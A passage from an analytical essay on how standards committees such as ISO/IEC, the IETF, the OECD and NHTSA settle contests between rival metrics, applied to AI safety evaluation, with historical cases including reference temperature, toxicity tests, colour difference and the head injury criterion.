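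The sponsor has to justify the proposal, nominate a project leader and supply a first draft or at least an outline. The countries that take an active part in the committee, known as P-members, then have 12 weeks to vote, though the chair can shorten this to eight. Two thirds of those voting must approve. At least four of the approving countries, or five in a larger committee, must also nominate experts to do the work. A country that votes against has to explain why, or its vote doesn't count.

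A working group then writes the working draft. P-members appoint most of its experts, who act in a personal capacity and not as their country's representatives. The project leader manages the work. The committee can also appoint a project editor to write and update the text on the group's instructions; otherwise, the project leader does this. The group works by consensus and continues until it agrees on a draft.

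At the next stage, the secretariat sends a committee draft to all the committee's members, who normally have eight weeks to comment. After compiling the comments and consulting the chair and project leader, the secretariat proposes discussing the comments at a meeting, circulating a revised draft or moving on to the enquiry stage. If at least two P-members object to going ahead without a meeting, the committee must hold one. The committee must respond to every comment but can reject any of them.

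The chair decides when the P-members have reached consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders judge whether an objection meets that description. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can still proceed, and the opponents can then appeal. If consensus is in doubt, the chair can treat a two-thirds vote as sufficient. The Directives also let the chair skip the committee stage, unless doing so could compromise consensus or quality.

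The enquiry draft goes to every national body, including those outside the committee, for a 12-week vote. If it passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and IEC publish it. If it passes but needs changes, the committee revises it and usually puts it to a final six-week vote, after which nobody may alter the technical content.

A project has 36 months from its acceptance to reach the final vote, and must reach the enquiry stage by month 30. The committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. If a project misses a deadline without an extension, the central office cancels it automatically. Commenting on the committee draft and voting on the enquiry draft together take only 20 weeks by default, so drafting and disagreement take up most of the time. The limit excludes time that laboratories spend comparing their results, which helps a committee that wants to check whether a new metric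 is reproducible before adopting it.

### Losing without a vote

The proposal's scope could exclude the red-team specialists' method before anyone has discussed it. If the scope is "automated measurement of unsafe responses to single prompts", it leaves out both their human testers and their long conversations. P-members vote on the proposal as a whole, so a country that wants some safety metric soon may accept a scope it would have written differently. To widen the scope later, the specialists need a consensus that it should change, and then approval from two thirds of the P-members voting. If 30 vote, 11 can block the change.

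A definition in a draft standard can exclude a way of measuring safety before the committee has debated it. If the draft defines a safety failure as a response that contains prohibited content, an uplift study doesn't measure safety failures, because it measures what people manage to do with the responses. Supporters of uplift studies would have to reopen debate on the definition before they could argue for their method, and by then other clauses may depend on it.

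The editor who writes the text also has influence. Suppose the working group agrees to include both the violation rate and the attack success rate. The editor might put the violation rate in the requirements and the attack success rate in an annex for information only. A laboratory could then follow the standard without running a red team. The group can overrule the editor, but its members have to notice the difference, draft an alternative and persuade the others to accept it, which is a lot of work for experts who do this alongside their jobs.

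Small groups of drafters have been important since the IEC, the first permanent international body for industrial standards, began. *Coordinating International Standards* (Yates and Murphy, 2007) describes its founding meeting in 1906, where 33 delegates from 13 countries discussed rules that British engineers had drafted and circulated beforehand. An American delegate thought it unwise to adopt them all at once and suggested giving them to a subcommittee. Yates and Murphy cite the historian Lagerstrom, who explains that subcommittees work because fewer people have a say and those few have more freedom to use their judgement. In the same years, scientists trying to agree on electrical units made faster progress by limiting their discussions to colleagues from national laboratories. Only a handful of countries had such laboratories, and the scientists reached agreement partly because this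 left out people who might have objected.

### Counting the votes

An enquiry draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The final vote uses the same rule. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. The table shows how the rule works when 30 countries take part.

| Voters | For | Against | P-members in favour | Negative share of all votes | Result |
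|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 P-members | 20 | 10 | 66.7% | 33.3% | Fails |
| 30 P-members | 22 | 8 | 73.3% | 26.7% | Fails |
| 30 P-members | 23 | 7 | 76.7% | 23.3% | Passes |
| 30 P-members, of whom 4 abstain | 20 | 6 | 76.9% | 23.1% | Passes |
| 18 P-members and 12 other countries | 23 | 7, all P-members | 61.1% | 23.3% | Fails |

A vote of 20 to 10 meets the two-thirds requirement exactly but fails because it has too many negative votes. With 30 votes cast, a draft needs 23 in favour, so eight countries can block it. The two-thirds requirement matters only when countries outside the committee also vote. The last row shows such a case, in which the outside countries can't outvote a divided committee.

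The sponsor of a draft with 20 supporters and ten opponents can get it approved by converting three opponents or by persuading four to abstain, perhaps by offering them something in another project. The sponsor may already have enough support to publish a Technical Specification, a less authoritative document that needs approval from only two thirds of the P-members voting. But ISO and IEC allow competing specifications, so the sponsor's rivals could publish one too.

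CEN gives larger countries more weight in its formal votes on European standards. Under ISO's rules, eight small countries could block a draft that Germany, France and Italy all supported. Weighted voting makes blocking a draft harder for small countries and easier for a few large ones. An approved European standard also has more force than an ISO standard, because CEN's members have to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

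NIST issues guidance, such as its January draft on automated benchmarks, without a ballot. Its staff write a draft, invite public comments and decide what to change. A group of objectors can't block the text, and a single researcher with a good argument might improve it. But a company or researcher whose metric NIST leaves out can't force a vote either. NIST avoids the bargaining that slows a committee, but bargaining can also produce commitment, and the companies that are supposed to use NIST's metric haven't agreed to anything.

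### Why sponsors wait

Approval rules let opponents stop a standard, but even participants who all want one might go without it for years. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee with a market in which one firm commits to a standard and the others follow. It models the committee as a war of attrition, in which each side tries to win by outlasting the other.

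In the earlier example, System B had the better average score and System A had the better worst-category score. Both developers would prefer either metric to none, because without an official one every customer asks for a different test. But each gains more if the committee chooses the metric on which its own system wins, so each waits for the other to yield.

A simple version of this contest gives the expected delay. Let winning be worth a and yielding be worth b, where a is greater than b and both are greater than zero. Neither developer gets anything until they agree, and both discount the future at a yearly rate r. A developer can yield at any time and collect b. If it waits for a short time dt instead, it loses about r × b × dt because the payoff comes later. In return there is a chance h × dt that its rival yields first, in which case it gets an extra a − b. If waiting were clearly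 better, it would never yield, and if yielding were clearly better, it would do so at once. For both developers to keep waiting with some chance of yielding, the gain and the loss must balance:

h(a − b) = rb, so h = rb / (a − b)

Either developer may be the one to yield, so agreement arrives at a rate of 2h per year. The average wait is 1/(2h), which gives

expected delay = (a − b) / (2rb)

With a = 10, b = 6 and r = 0.1, the expected delay is 3.3 years. If winning is worth 8 instead, the delay falls to 1.7 years. The delay depends on how much better winning is than yielding, so a committee can shorten it by making yielding more attractive, for example by giving companies time to adapt before the new metric applies.

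Individual contests vary a lot around these averages. About 41 percent last longer than three years, the normal ISO/IEC limit, when winning is worth 10, compared with about 17 percent when it is worth 8. A real deadline would change how the developers behave, and might lead them to hold out until just before it.

The contest is also wasteful, because each developer's expected payoff is 6, the same as if it had yielded at the start. If they had tossed a coin on the first day, each would have expected 8. The case for waiting is stronger when one metric is better and only its sponsor knows. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009), delay helps select the better proposal, presumably because its sponsor is willing to hold out longer. Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate random choice can do better or worse than this contest. A neutral participant who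 breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. A committee chair who can declare a consensus over objections has nearly this role.

Farrell and Saloner conclude that committees are slower than markets but more likely to coordinate, and that they do better overall even when speed has value. Committees do better still if participants can also act alone while the talks continue. For instance, a developer might start publishing all its results in its preferred metric, putting pressure on the others to follow.

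These results consider only the interests of the people who negotiate. In the calculation above, a and b are the values to the two developers, and no term represents the people a dangerous answer might harm. If both developers preferred the same metric, they would agree on it at once, even if it missed most of the danger.

### When companies joined the internet's standards body

The best evidence that conflicting interests slow committees down comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces many of the standards that run the internet. Most of its early members were academic and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private organisations rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 percent in 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) tested whether this change slowed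 agreement.

Simcoe uses a different model of bargaining, in which members can make concessions and the technology improves while the committee argues. Some delay is useful in this model because it leads to a better standard. Delay becomes excessive when members have favourites and lose a lot by conceding.

The data cover 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, of which 2,601 were revised at least once. Simcoe measured conflict by what he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations in the year before a draft arrived. Comparing this ratio with delay could mislead, because commercially important standards might also be technically harder. Simcoe therefore used documents that the IETF publishes but doesn't endorse as standards, such as experimental proposals and advice on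 implementation, to estimate how long review would take without a conflict. These documents go through the same review, often in the same working group, but companies have much less reason to fight over them.

Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for the other documents. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation widened this gap by 7.8 days. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points, which implies 234 extra days, or nearly eight months.

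The size of the effect, though not its direction, depends on the method. Simcoe found an effect of 5.4 days per point when he compared documents from the same working group, 12.3 when he corrected for the possibility that controversial drafts had switched from one type of document to the other, and 4.2 when he looked at standards alone. The effect was strongest for standards close to applications, where companies were introducing most of the new products, and weak or absent for some of the older technology underneath.

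In most of the estimates, standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer than the other documents. Simcoe suggests these authors had less to trade. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, while a university researcher may be working on only one. If the same is true of AI metrics, academic proposals could face longer delays even when they are technically sound.

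The study supports the claim that commercial conflict delays agreement, at least in this organisation. It assumes that the other documents provoke little conflict, and the mailing lists show who took part but not what they wanted. Patents held by participating organisations, a more direct measure of one possible source of conflict, had a small and statistically uncertain effect in the main comparison. The study also doesn't measure whether the slower standards were worse. The IETF works by "rough consensus" among individuals, without national votes, so the 7.8-day figure can't be applied to an ISO committee.

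The stakes are different too. Internet standards make products work together, so a company that backs the losing design may have to rebuild its product. Commercially, a safety metric mainly affects which products look safe and who has to pay for testing, since it doesn't have to make chatbots compatible with each other. This could still produce fierce conflict, but no comparable study has measured it for AI.

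### Technical merit and power

Scholars disagree about what decides these contests. The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli argued in 1999 that technical rationality matters more than power in international standardisation. On this view, committee members share professional training and rules of evidence, and the procedure helps them find the best answer. The rule that countries must give technical reasons for voting against a draft fits this account.

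The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in a 1991 study of global communications that countries can often choose among several agreements, each better for everyone than no agreement. They disagree about which one to adopt, and power determines the outcome. A strong state can influence who takes part, what the rules are and how much others lose by refusing. The two developers in the war of attrition have the same problem, but neither is strong enough to impose its choice.

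Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe gave a different account of power in 2003, arguing that influence depends on how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. Countries with a single, well-coordinated national body hear about new projects early and can present a common position. Graz, in *Global Norms in the Twenty-First Century*, contrasts Europe's more centralised system with the hundreds of private sectoral bodies in the United States. The ISO/IEC rules reward early coordination, because each country has one vote and no one can make technical changes after the final ballot. If Mattli and Büthe are right, a country with excellent AI laboratories could still have little influence unless its companies and researchers work through its national body.

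Graz criticises Mattli and his co-authors for reducing power to what researchers can define in advance and count. He emphasises structural power, the ability to change the conditions in which others act. In AI, a developer may have this kind of power if its benchmark is already built into the software that most evaluators use. The difficulty of switching to another benchmark can then work in the developer's favour, even if its representatives say very little in committee.

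These accounts are easier to reconcile than their authors suggest. Technical argument can eliminate a metric that laboratories can't reproduce, but it can't decide whether an official score should reflect average or worst-case performance. Interests and power have more influence on questions of this kind, and most disagreements between the measurement traditions involve at least one such question. Simcoe's results also count against a purely technical account, since commercial participation shouldn't affect the two types of document so differently if committees are only looking for the best design. But he studied how long decisions took, not whose proposal won, so his results can't show which account of power is correct.

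A committee's written record won't show whether an objection to a metric is self-interested. A company that dislikes a metric because its products score badly can object that the prompts are unrepresentative or the scoring is noisy. The objection will often be correct, and it will look the same as one from a disinterested statistician.

### Looking for a friendlier body

A sponsor that expects to lose in one organisation can take its proposal to another, a practice known as forum shopping. Simcoe cites two 2009 lists of standard-setting organisations in information and communications technology alone, one with 298 entries and the other with more than 400.

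In a model by Lerner and Tirole that Simcoe summarises, the sponsor chooses the friendliest organisation whose approval will still persuade users. An industry consortium of the sponsor's allies might approve the metric within months, but customers and regulators might not take that approval seriously. ISO's approval is more convincing because it is harder to get. A well-known company may be able to go to a friendlier body than a start-up can, because its reputation already gives users some reason to trust the metric.

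Forum shopping can reduce conflict within each committee, because people with incompatible proposals no longer serve on the same one. Supporters of violation rates and supporters of attack success rates could each get a standard quickly this way. But buyers and regulators would then have to choose between two official metrics, so the conflict would continue outside the committees.

Competition from consortia also changes the formal standards bodies. Graz reports that consortia often reach agreement in less than a year, which suits companies whose products last only 12 to 18 months. ISO and CEN responded by creating new types of document that they can publish faster and that may need less consensus. ISO and IEC now let a committee start work on one of these, the Publicly Available Specification, by a simple majority when the market urgently needs it. They allow competing specifications on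 the same subject, as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard.

Organisations can limit forum shopping internally. An advisory board at the IETF has to approve every new working group, partly to stop sponsors from moving a proposal to a more sympathetic group. In ISO and IEC, the central office or the committee's leaders check new proposals against existing work. No one has similar authority across all the organisations. Agreements between the European and international bodies allow them to adopt the same standard at the same time, so a sponsor with strong support in Europe can start there and gain international status as well. That route depends on the bodies' willingness to accept each other's work, and ISO and CEN are in dispute over AI standards.

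## One metric, several or none: how contests end

A committee can settle a contest without picking a winner. In the earlier example, the argument between supporters of the violation rate and supporters of the attack success rate could end in five ways. Each would give different information to a buyer comparing two chatbots.

| Ending | What the committee publishes | What the buyer can compare |
|---|---|---|
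| One winner | The violation rate alone | All products, on one number |
| Hybrid | A new score that combines both rates | All products, but not with older results |
| Several winners | Both rates, each official | Only products that report the same rate, unless someone can convert one into the other |
| Method only | Rules for running and reporting any test | How carefully each developer tested |
| Postponement | Nothing yet | Whatever developers choose to report |

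The contests over AI metrics are too recent to show which conditions lead to which ending. Some older ones have run their full course.

### One winner: the temperature of a metre

Metal expands as it warms, so an exact length means little without a temperature. Steel grows by 11 or 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a steel bar that is one metre long at 0 °C is about 0.23 mm longer at 20 °C. If one factory makes steel bars that are one metre long at 0 °C and another makes bars that are one metre long at 20 °C, the two factories' bars will differ by about that amount when compared at the same temperature. Brass expands about twice as much as steel, so brass and steel parts that match at 0 °C may not fit together in a warm workshop.

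Early in the twentieth century, different countries and firms used different reference temperatures. Doiron (2007), in *20 °C*, reconstructs the dispute over which to adopt from letters he found in his office at NIST. NIST's predecessor, the US Bureau of Standards, led the campaign for 20 °C, so the account mostly follows the American side, though it quotes the others.

The scientists who kept the metre at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in Paris wanted the reference temperature to be 0 °C. The official metre was the length of a platinum-iridium bar at the melting point of ice. Nineteenth-century laboratories could reproduce that temperature better than any room temperature. A standard for use at 20 °C would also depend on an estimate of how much its metal expanded between 0 °C and 20 °C. Doiron thinks the scientists cared more about such questions of principle than about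 what was practical in a factory.

The British wanted 62 °F (16.67 °C), which they considered the average temperature of a workshop. The Americans, the Germans and nearly all the other Europeans preferred 20 °C. American laboratories and workshops were usually about that warm, and the sugar industry and the makers of laboratory glassware already used it. Because 20 °C is exactly 68 °F, it also made calculations easier. Carl Edvard Johansson, the Swedish inventor of the gauge block (a block of precisely known length for checking tools and parts), added that at 62 °F a worker's body heat affected a gauge sooner, leaving less time to adjust it.

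The treaty conference that oversees the metric system endorsed 0 °C for industrial gauges in the 1910s, but most of industry ignored it. Johansson found customers working at 0 °C, 14 °C, 25 °C and 62 °F, and adjusted his blocks for each. He concluded from a single American calibration report that the United States used about 66 °F, which nobody else did, and marked his blocks for the American market accordingly. When the country entered the First World War, the US Army's Ordnance Department proposed 66 °F as the standard for all gauges because it planned to check them against those blocks. Johansson's guess nearly became official, but the Bureau of Standards held out for 68 °F and won.

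The United States proposed 20 °C to the conference in 1927. The conference put off the decision and referred it to a committee made up of the national laboratories of the United States, France, Britain and Germany, and the director of the International Bureau. The Americans then wrote to their manufacturers, engineering societies and government departments. Every reply but one supported 20 °C, and the exception only asked for a more detailed survey. Britain continued to argue for 62 °F but promised to follow an international agreement. On 15 April 1931 the International Committee for Weights and Measures adopted 20 °C unanimously and without discussion. ISO made it the subject of its first standard, ISO 1, in 1951.

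A single winner suited this contest because parts from different factories had to fit together, and a second official temperature would have defeated that purpose. Yielding was also easy for the British. Moving from 62 °F to 68 °F changes a one-inch steel gauge by about a thousandth of a millimetre, which Doiron says was not a serious problem given the manufacturing tolerances of the time. The war of attrition model described earlier predicts quick agreement in such a case.

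### A hybrid that left too much error

Before the vote, French metrologists proposed a compromise. A measure labelled "one metre" would be 1 metre plus 220 micrometres long at 20 °C, whatever its material. The extra 220 micrometres allowed for 20 degrees of warming at an assumed 11 micrometres per degree. A typical steel bar would still be about one metre long at 0 °C, as the definition required, and workshops could check it at 20 °C.

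The idea had a precedent in commercial weighing. Air slightly buoys up anything on a scale, by an amount that depends on the object's density. Metrologists had long used a "conventional" mass, which treats every weight as if it had the density of brass. For most metal weights, this gets the correction right to within 10 percent, which is good enough for trade, and the system is still in use.

The remaining error was too large for length measurement. If a steel expands by 12 micrometres per metre per degree instead of 11, the compromise leaves an error of 20 micrometres per metre, or 2 micrometres on a 100 mm gauge block. Johansson's 100 mm block was already accurate to within 0.1 micrometres in 1912. An American metrologist also complained that the physical meaning of the new quantity was "not readily apparent", and the Germans rejected it as unclear.

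A hybrid metric can therefore work if its error is too small to matter to its users and they can still say what the number means. An average of the violation rate and the attack success rate would fail the second condition, because a score of 5 percent would no longer be a share of anything.

### Several winners: three ways to test a poison

Toxicologists long measured how poisonous a substance is by its LD50, the dose expected to kill half of the animals that receive it. In the classical test, they gave each of several groups of animals a different dose, counted the deaths and estimated the dose at which half would die. METR's time horizon applies the same idea to the length of tasks.

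The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made the classical test official in 1981 as Guideline 401. According to its *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines* (2001), the OECD reduced the number of animals per test from 30 to 20 in 1987 because of concern about animal welfare. Criticism continued, and groups in three countries developed replacements.

The British Toxicology Society proposed the fixed-dose procedure in 1984. It was adopted in 1992 after British and international trials, according to the European test method *Acute Oral Toxicity*. Testers give five animals a dose of 5, 50, 300 or 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They look for "evident toxicity", meaning signs clear enough to predict that the next dose up would kill or severely poison most animals. Suppose they start at 300. If two or more animals die, they go down to 50. If none shows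 evident toxicity or dies, they go up to 2,000. If some show evident toxicity and no more than one dies, they can classify the substance and stop.

The second replacement, the acute toxic class method, also moves between fixed doses, but it uses groups of three animals and counts deaths. *The international validation study of the acute toxic class method (oral)* (Schlede, Mischke and colleagues, 1995) describes its international trial, which the German government sponsored. Nine laboratories in five countries tested the method on 20 substances, and it needed 70 percent fewer animals on average than the LD50 test.

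American researchers and institutions promoted the third, the up-and-down procedure. Bruce (1985) adapted it from a wartime method for testing how easily explosives go off. Testers dose one animal at a time. They usually multiply the next animal's dose by 3.2 if the last one survived and divide it by 3.2 if it died. For example, if animals survive 100 and 320 milligrams per kilogram but the third dies at about 1,000, the fourth receives 320 again. The doses soon cluster around the LD50. The American standards organisation ASTM adopted the method in 1987, according to the OECD's *Test No. 425*.

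The OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001) compares the three:

| Procedure | Animals per test | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose (Guideline 420) | 5 to 7 | 1 | Range for the LD50 |
| Acute toxic class (Guideline 423) | About 7 | 2 to 3 | Range for the LD50 |
| Up-and-down (Guideline 425) | 6 to 9 | 2 to 3 | LD50 estimate with a confidence interval |

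No single procedure had every property that OECD members valued. Most authorities only had to put a chemical in a toxicity class, so a range for its LD50 was enough. But some regulators of pesticides and consumer products wanted a point estimate with a confidence interval, and some systems calculated the toxicity of a mixture from the LD50 of each ingredient. Only the up-and-down procedure supplied such estimates, while the fixed-dose procedure killed the fewest animals.

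Scientific endorsement was also divided. *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity*, a summary from the Canadian Council on Animal Care, lists European endorsement of the fixed-dose and acute toxic class methods but no American validation of either.

The OECD therefore kept all three and had experts revise them to fit one classification, the Globally Harmonised System, which separates its classes at LD50 values of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. The OECD adopted the revised versions in December 2001 and deleted the classical test, *Test No. 401*, on 17 December 2002. Laboratories and governments had the year in between to learn the new methods.

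### Why three tests were tolerable

Under a 1981 OECD decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data, member countries accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed an OECD guideline and good laboratory practice. The decision covers all three procedures, so a regulator who prefers one can't reject a study simply because it used another, and a company doesn't have to repeat the experiment for each country. The US rule, EPA's *TSCA acute oral toxicity*, also lets companies use any of the three in place of the traditional test.

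Mutual acceptance also gave the OECD a way to retire the classical test without banning it. Studies that began before the deletion were still covered, but regulators could refuse any that began later. Few companies would risk having to pay for a second study.

The shared classes make the results look more comparable than they are. The OECD warns that each procedure can put a substance in a stricter or more lenient class than its true LD50 warrants, especially if the risk of death rises slowly with the dose. Choosing one procedure wouldn't have removed the problem. In the trial by Schlede and colleagues, every laboratory used the same method, but only 72 percent of their results were identical. All the laboratories agreed on five of the 20 substances when they used eight narrow classes. They agreed on eight when they used the EU's four broader classes for chemicals, though broader classes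 improve agreement partly by ignoring real differences between substances.

Laboratories also do not use the three procedures equally. Sewell, Andrew and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance to support the use of evident toxicity*, suggest that the subjectivity of "evident toxicity" may be discouraging use of the fixed-dose procedure, even though it uses fewer animals. They examined 120 pairs of past studies, each with a lower and a higher dose of the same substance, to see which signs at the lower dose predicted deaths at the higher one. In this sample, loss of coordination always did, but it appeared in only 9 percent of the cases where the higher dose proved toxic. A list of such signs could help laboratories agree when one appears, but they would still have to rely on judgement when none does.

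### Two winners: measuring colour

A paint maker checking a new batch against a sample needs a number for how different the two colours look. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for measuring colour, published a system in 1931 that could specify a colour but couldn't provide that number. Differences that looked equal could be ten times as long in one part of the system's diagram as in another. Luo (2002), in *Development of colour-difference formulae*, counts more than 20 formulas developed before 1976 to solve this problem.

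In 1976 the CIE recommended two colour spaces, CIELAB and CIELUV. They share a lightness scale, L*, and treat the difference between two colours as a distance. In CIELAB it is

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

where a* runs roughly from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. CIELUV uses the same formula with two other coordinates, u* and v*.

The CIE intended CIELAB for industries that colour surfaces, such as textiles and paint, and CIELUV for those that mix coloured light, such as television. CIELUV has a diagram on which the mixture of two lights always lies on the straight line between them. This is useful for designing displays but irrelevant to dyeing.

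Luo doesn't describe the committee's debate, but his review suggests why it didn't choose between CIELUV and CIELAB. The CIE had already recommended CIELUV's forerunner in 1964, and ISO had adopted CIELAB's for textiles in 1971. The experiments didn't favour either space. Both generally fitted the data poorly, though no worse than the alternatives, and the data were hard to combine. One influential set recorded the judgements of a single observer looking into an instrument, while another used coloured samples. Researchers also found that the ranking of formulas could depend on the statistical test used.

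The two official colour spaces can rank the similarity of colours differently. On an ordinary computer screen, pure red is closer to pure green (171 units) than to pure blue (176) in CIELAB, but closer to blue (250) than to green (270) in CIELUV. Industry usually deals with much smaller differences, but a buyer who demands "a difference below 1" still has to specify which formula to use.

This drawback was acceptable because dyers and television engineers seldom had to compare their numbers. Two metrics cause more trouble when one product must satisfy both groups, as when a designer wants a printed logo to match the one on a screen.

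The CIE's *Colorimetry* (2007) describes both spaces as widely used, but users moved towards CIELAB for calculating colour differences. Luo reports that researchers after 1976 usually built new formulas by modifying CIELAB, and the CIE's later recommendation, CIEDE2000, is one of these. His review concentrates on industries that colour surfaces, so it is weaker evidence about what display engineers preferred.

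### Agreeing on the method, or waiting

Specialists who can't agree on what to measure may still agree on how to test carefully. The international network of AI institutes, for example, issued guidance on running benchmarks but let evaluators choose which ones to run. Readers can then judge the quality of each test, but if two models were tested for different harms, they can't tell which model is safer, even if both tests were careful. Ending a contest this way suits a field in which specialists still dispute the concepts being measured, provided that nobody needs a ranking yet.

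The OECD did nearly the reverse, fixing the classes and letting the test vary. It could do this because toxicologists already had LD50 values for many substances and could check each new procedure against them. AI evaluators have no comparable set of models already known to be more or less dangerous, so a committee that wanted to map violation rates and attack success rates onto shared safety classes would have little to calibrate the mapping against.

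Postponing a decision is easiest for a committee, but the lack of a standard continues to cause problems for users, as it did for Johansson's customers. Postponement can still be worthwhile if the participants know what they are waiting for. The 1927 conference named the committee's members and told them to report by March 1929, although the decision took two years longer. In 1999 the OECD's members agreed in principle to delete the classical toxicity test once experts had revised the alternatives. They set a timetable and extended it when questions about mixtures and legal consequences arose. Both groups were waiting for work that someone could finish, whereas a committee split between average and worst-case scores would have no such work to wait for.

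## What decides which metric wins

Six factors could explain why a body chooses one metric over its rivals. The metric may measure the intended property better, or be easier for laboratories to reproduce. It may be cheap, or easier for officials to defend when an outsider challenges a result. It may suit the body's mandate and the skills of its staff. Or its sponsor may have had the money to develop it and the people to argue for it.

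Winning metrics often have several of these advantages, so a win alone doesn't show which of them mattered. This is easier to tell when rival metrics have different advantages.

| Factor | What one would observe if it were decisive |
|---|---|
| Fit to the construct | The body changes its metric once a rival predicts the real harm better |
| Reproducibility | The body gives up a metric when laboratories disagree, even if nobody has a better one |
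| Cost | The body keeps the cheaper test although it knows the dearer one would change some verdicts |
| Defensibility | Staff trust one metric for internal work but write a simpler one into rules that people can challenge |
| Mandate and skills | Bodies with the same evidence and different duties choose differently |
| Sponsor's resources | Well-funded parties get their way even when the evidence is against them |

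The head injury criterion (HIC), used in US car regulation, has a record long enough to check against this list. It turns the movement of a crash-test dummy's head into a single number, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has set limits on that number since the 1970s.

### From cracked skulls to a formula

In 1954 Ford commissioned Wayne State University in Detroit to find out how hard a blow the front of the head can take. The researchers dropped cadaver heads and whole embalmed cadavers onto steel blocks, according to *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards* (Fenner, Thomas et al., 2005). They could see fractures this way but not concussions. Hospitals, however, had observed that the two injuries tend to occur together. *Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint* (Eppinger, Sun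 et al., 1999), NHTSA's own history of the metric, reports that 80 percent of concussion patients also had a linear skull fracture. The researchers therefore treated a blow that cracks the skull as a guide to a blow that injures the brain.

Their work produced the Wayne State tolerance curve, which shows that people can survive a harder blow if it is shorter. According to the UBC Wiki, a university site, researchers drew the curve by hand through the data points. In 1966 Charles Gadd of General Motors turned it into a severity index. He raised the acceleration a, in multiples of gravity (g), to the power 2.5 and added it up over the whole impact:

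GSI = ∫ a^2.5 dt

The exponent determines how heavily the index weights acceleration relative to duration. With an exponent of 2.5, doubling the acceleration raises the index as much as making the blow 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as long. NHTSA initially used Gadd's index with a limit of 1000.

In 1971 John Versace of Ford proposed the version that became HIC. It uses the mean acceleration over an interval, and a computer searches for the interval that gives the highest result:

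HIC = max (t₂ − t₁) × [mean acceleration from t₁ to t₂]^2.5

Both indices are calculated with time in seconds. Suppose a head takes two blows of 100 g, each lasting 6 milliseconds, with 20 milliseconds between them. Each blow adds 600 to Gadd's index, so the total is 1200 and the car fails. The HIC is only 600, because any interval that includes both blows also includes the gap, which lowers the mean.

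The longest interval the rule allows also matters. For a constant acceleration of 60 g, the bracket comes to 60^2.5, or about 27,885. Over 36 milliseconds, the HIC is 0.036 × 27,885, or about 1004, which just fails a limit of 1000. If the interval can't exceed 15 milliseconds, the same blow has a HIC of about 418, which passes a limit of 700.

NHTSA has used both pairs of numbers. Without a cap on duration, 20 g lasting 0.6 seconds would score 1073, over the limit of 1000, although tests on volunteers suggested that such long, gentle events seldom injure anyone. In 1986 the agency considered a cap of 17 milliseconds with the same limit. That would have cut the failure rate in the available crash tests from 46 to 35 percent. NHTSA didn't want to change the pass rate much, so it chose 36 milliseconds. Eppinger and colleagues proposed the second pair in 1999, and NHTSA put it into the rule in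 2000. The change lowered the acceleration allowed in a steady 15-millisecond blow from 85 g to 74 g, but raised it from 60 g to 74 g for blows lasting 36 milliseconds or more.

The two versions gave similar overall results. Of 295 crash tests, 260 passed both and 18 failed both. Ten failed only the new version and seven failed only the old one, so the verdict changed for 17 tests, but the total number of failures rose by three.

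### Skulls, brains and rotation

The rule is supposed to prevent head injuries, including brain injuries, but the evidence behind HIC is mostly about skull fractures. NHTSA's risk curve comes from 54 impacts. The lowest HIC with a fracture was 450 and the highest without one was 2351, so a score between them can occur with or without a fracture. At the limit of 700, the curve gives a 31 percent risk of skull fracture, while Fenner and colleagues give 5 percent. Both figures go back to data that Prasad and Mertz analysed in 1985, so much of the gap probably comes from different statistical methods.

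The most common objection to HIC is that its formula has no term for rotation. James Newman, a biomechanical engineer, told the 2005 workshop that most head injuries are now thought to be more closely linked to rotation than to straight-line movement. He added that HIC doesn't distinguish between types of injury and that its developers considered only frontal blows. Mueller notes that US rules nevertheless apply HIC to side crashes against a pole. Another participant, James McElhaney, said that studies of monkeys and people suggest the head tolerates only half as much from the side as from the front.

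Defenders reply that linear and rotational acceleration tend to rise together, so limiting one also restrains the other. Newman accepted that experiments show a strong correlation. Andrew Mellor of the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs motor sport, had studied 17 racing crashes and found HIC almost always proportional to both. This defence is reasonable for the kinds of crash that people have studied. It would fail if engineers found a design that reduced linear but not rotational acceleration, and a rule that limits only linear acceleration gives them no reason to avoid such a design.

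The other reply is that nobody had a replacement ready. *Internal Head Injury Assessment*, a paper published while Gadd's index was official, already listed models of the brain among the rival methods. NHTSA looked at computer models of the head and brain again in 1999 and acknowledged their progress, but considered it premature to base a rule on them.

HIC may also miss milder injuries. According to figures Thomas Gennarelli presented at the workshop, a 15-millisecond HIC of 230 corresponds to a 50 percent chance of a mild traumatic brain injury. In 40 official compliance tests of vehicles from 1996 to 1999, driver dummies averaged 222 and passenger dummies 239. Those averages were well within the limit, but if Gennarelli's figure applies to dummies, they implied a roughly 50 percent chance of a mild brain injury.

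How well HIC measures head injury therefore can't fully explain why NHTSA kept it. But these doubts don't show that NHTSA ignored validity, because the agency had no other head metric that it considered both better and ready to use.

### The dummy in court

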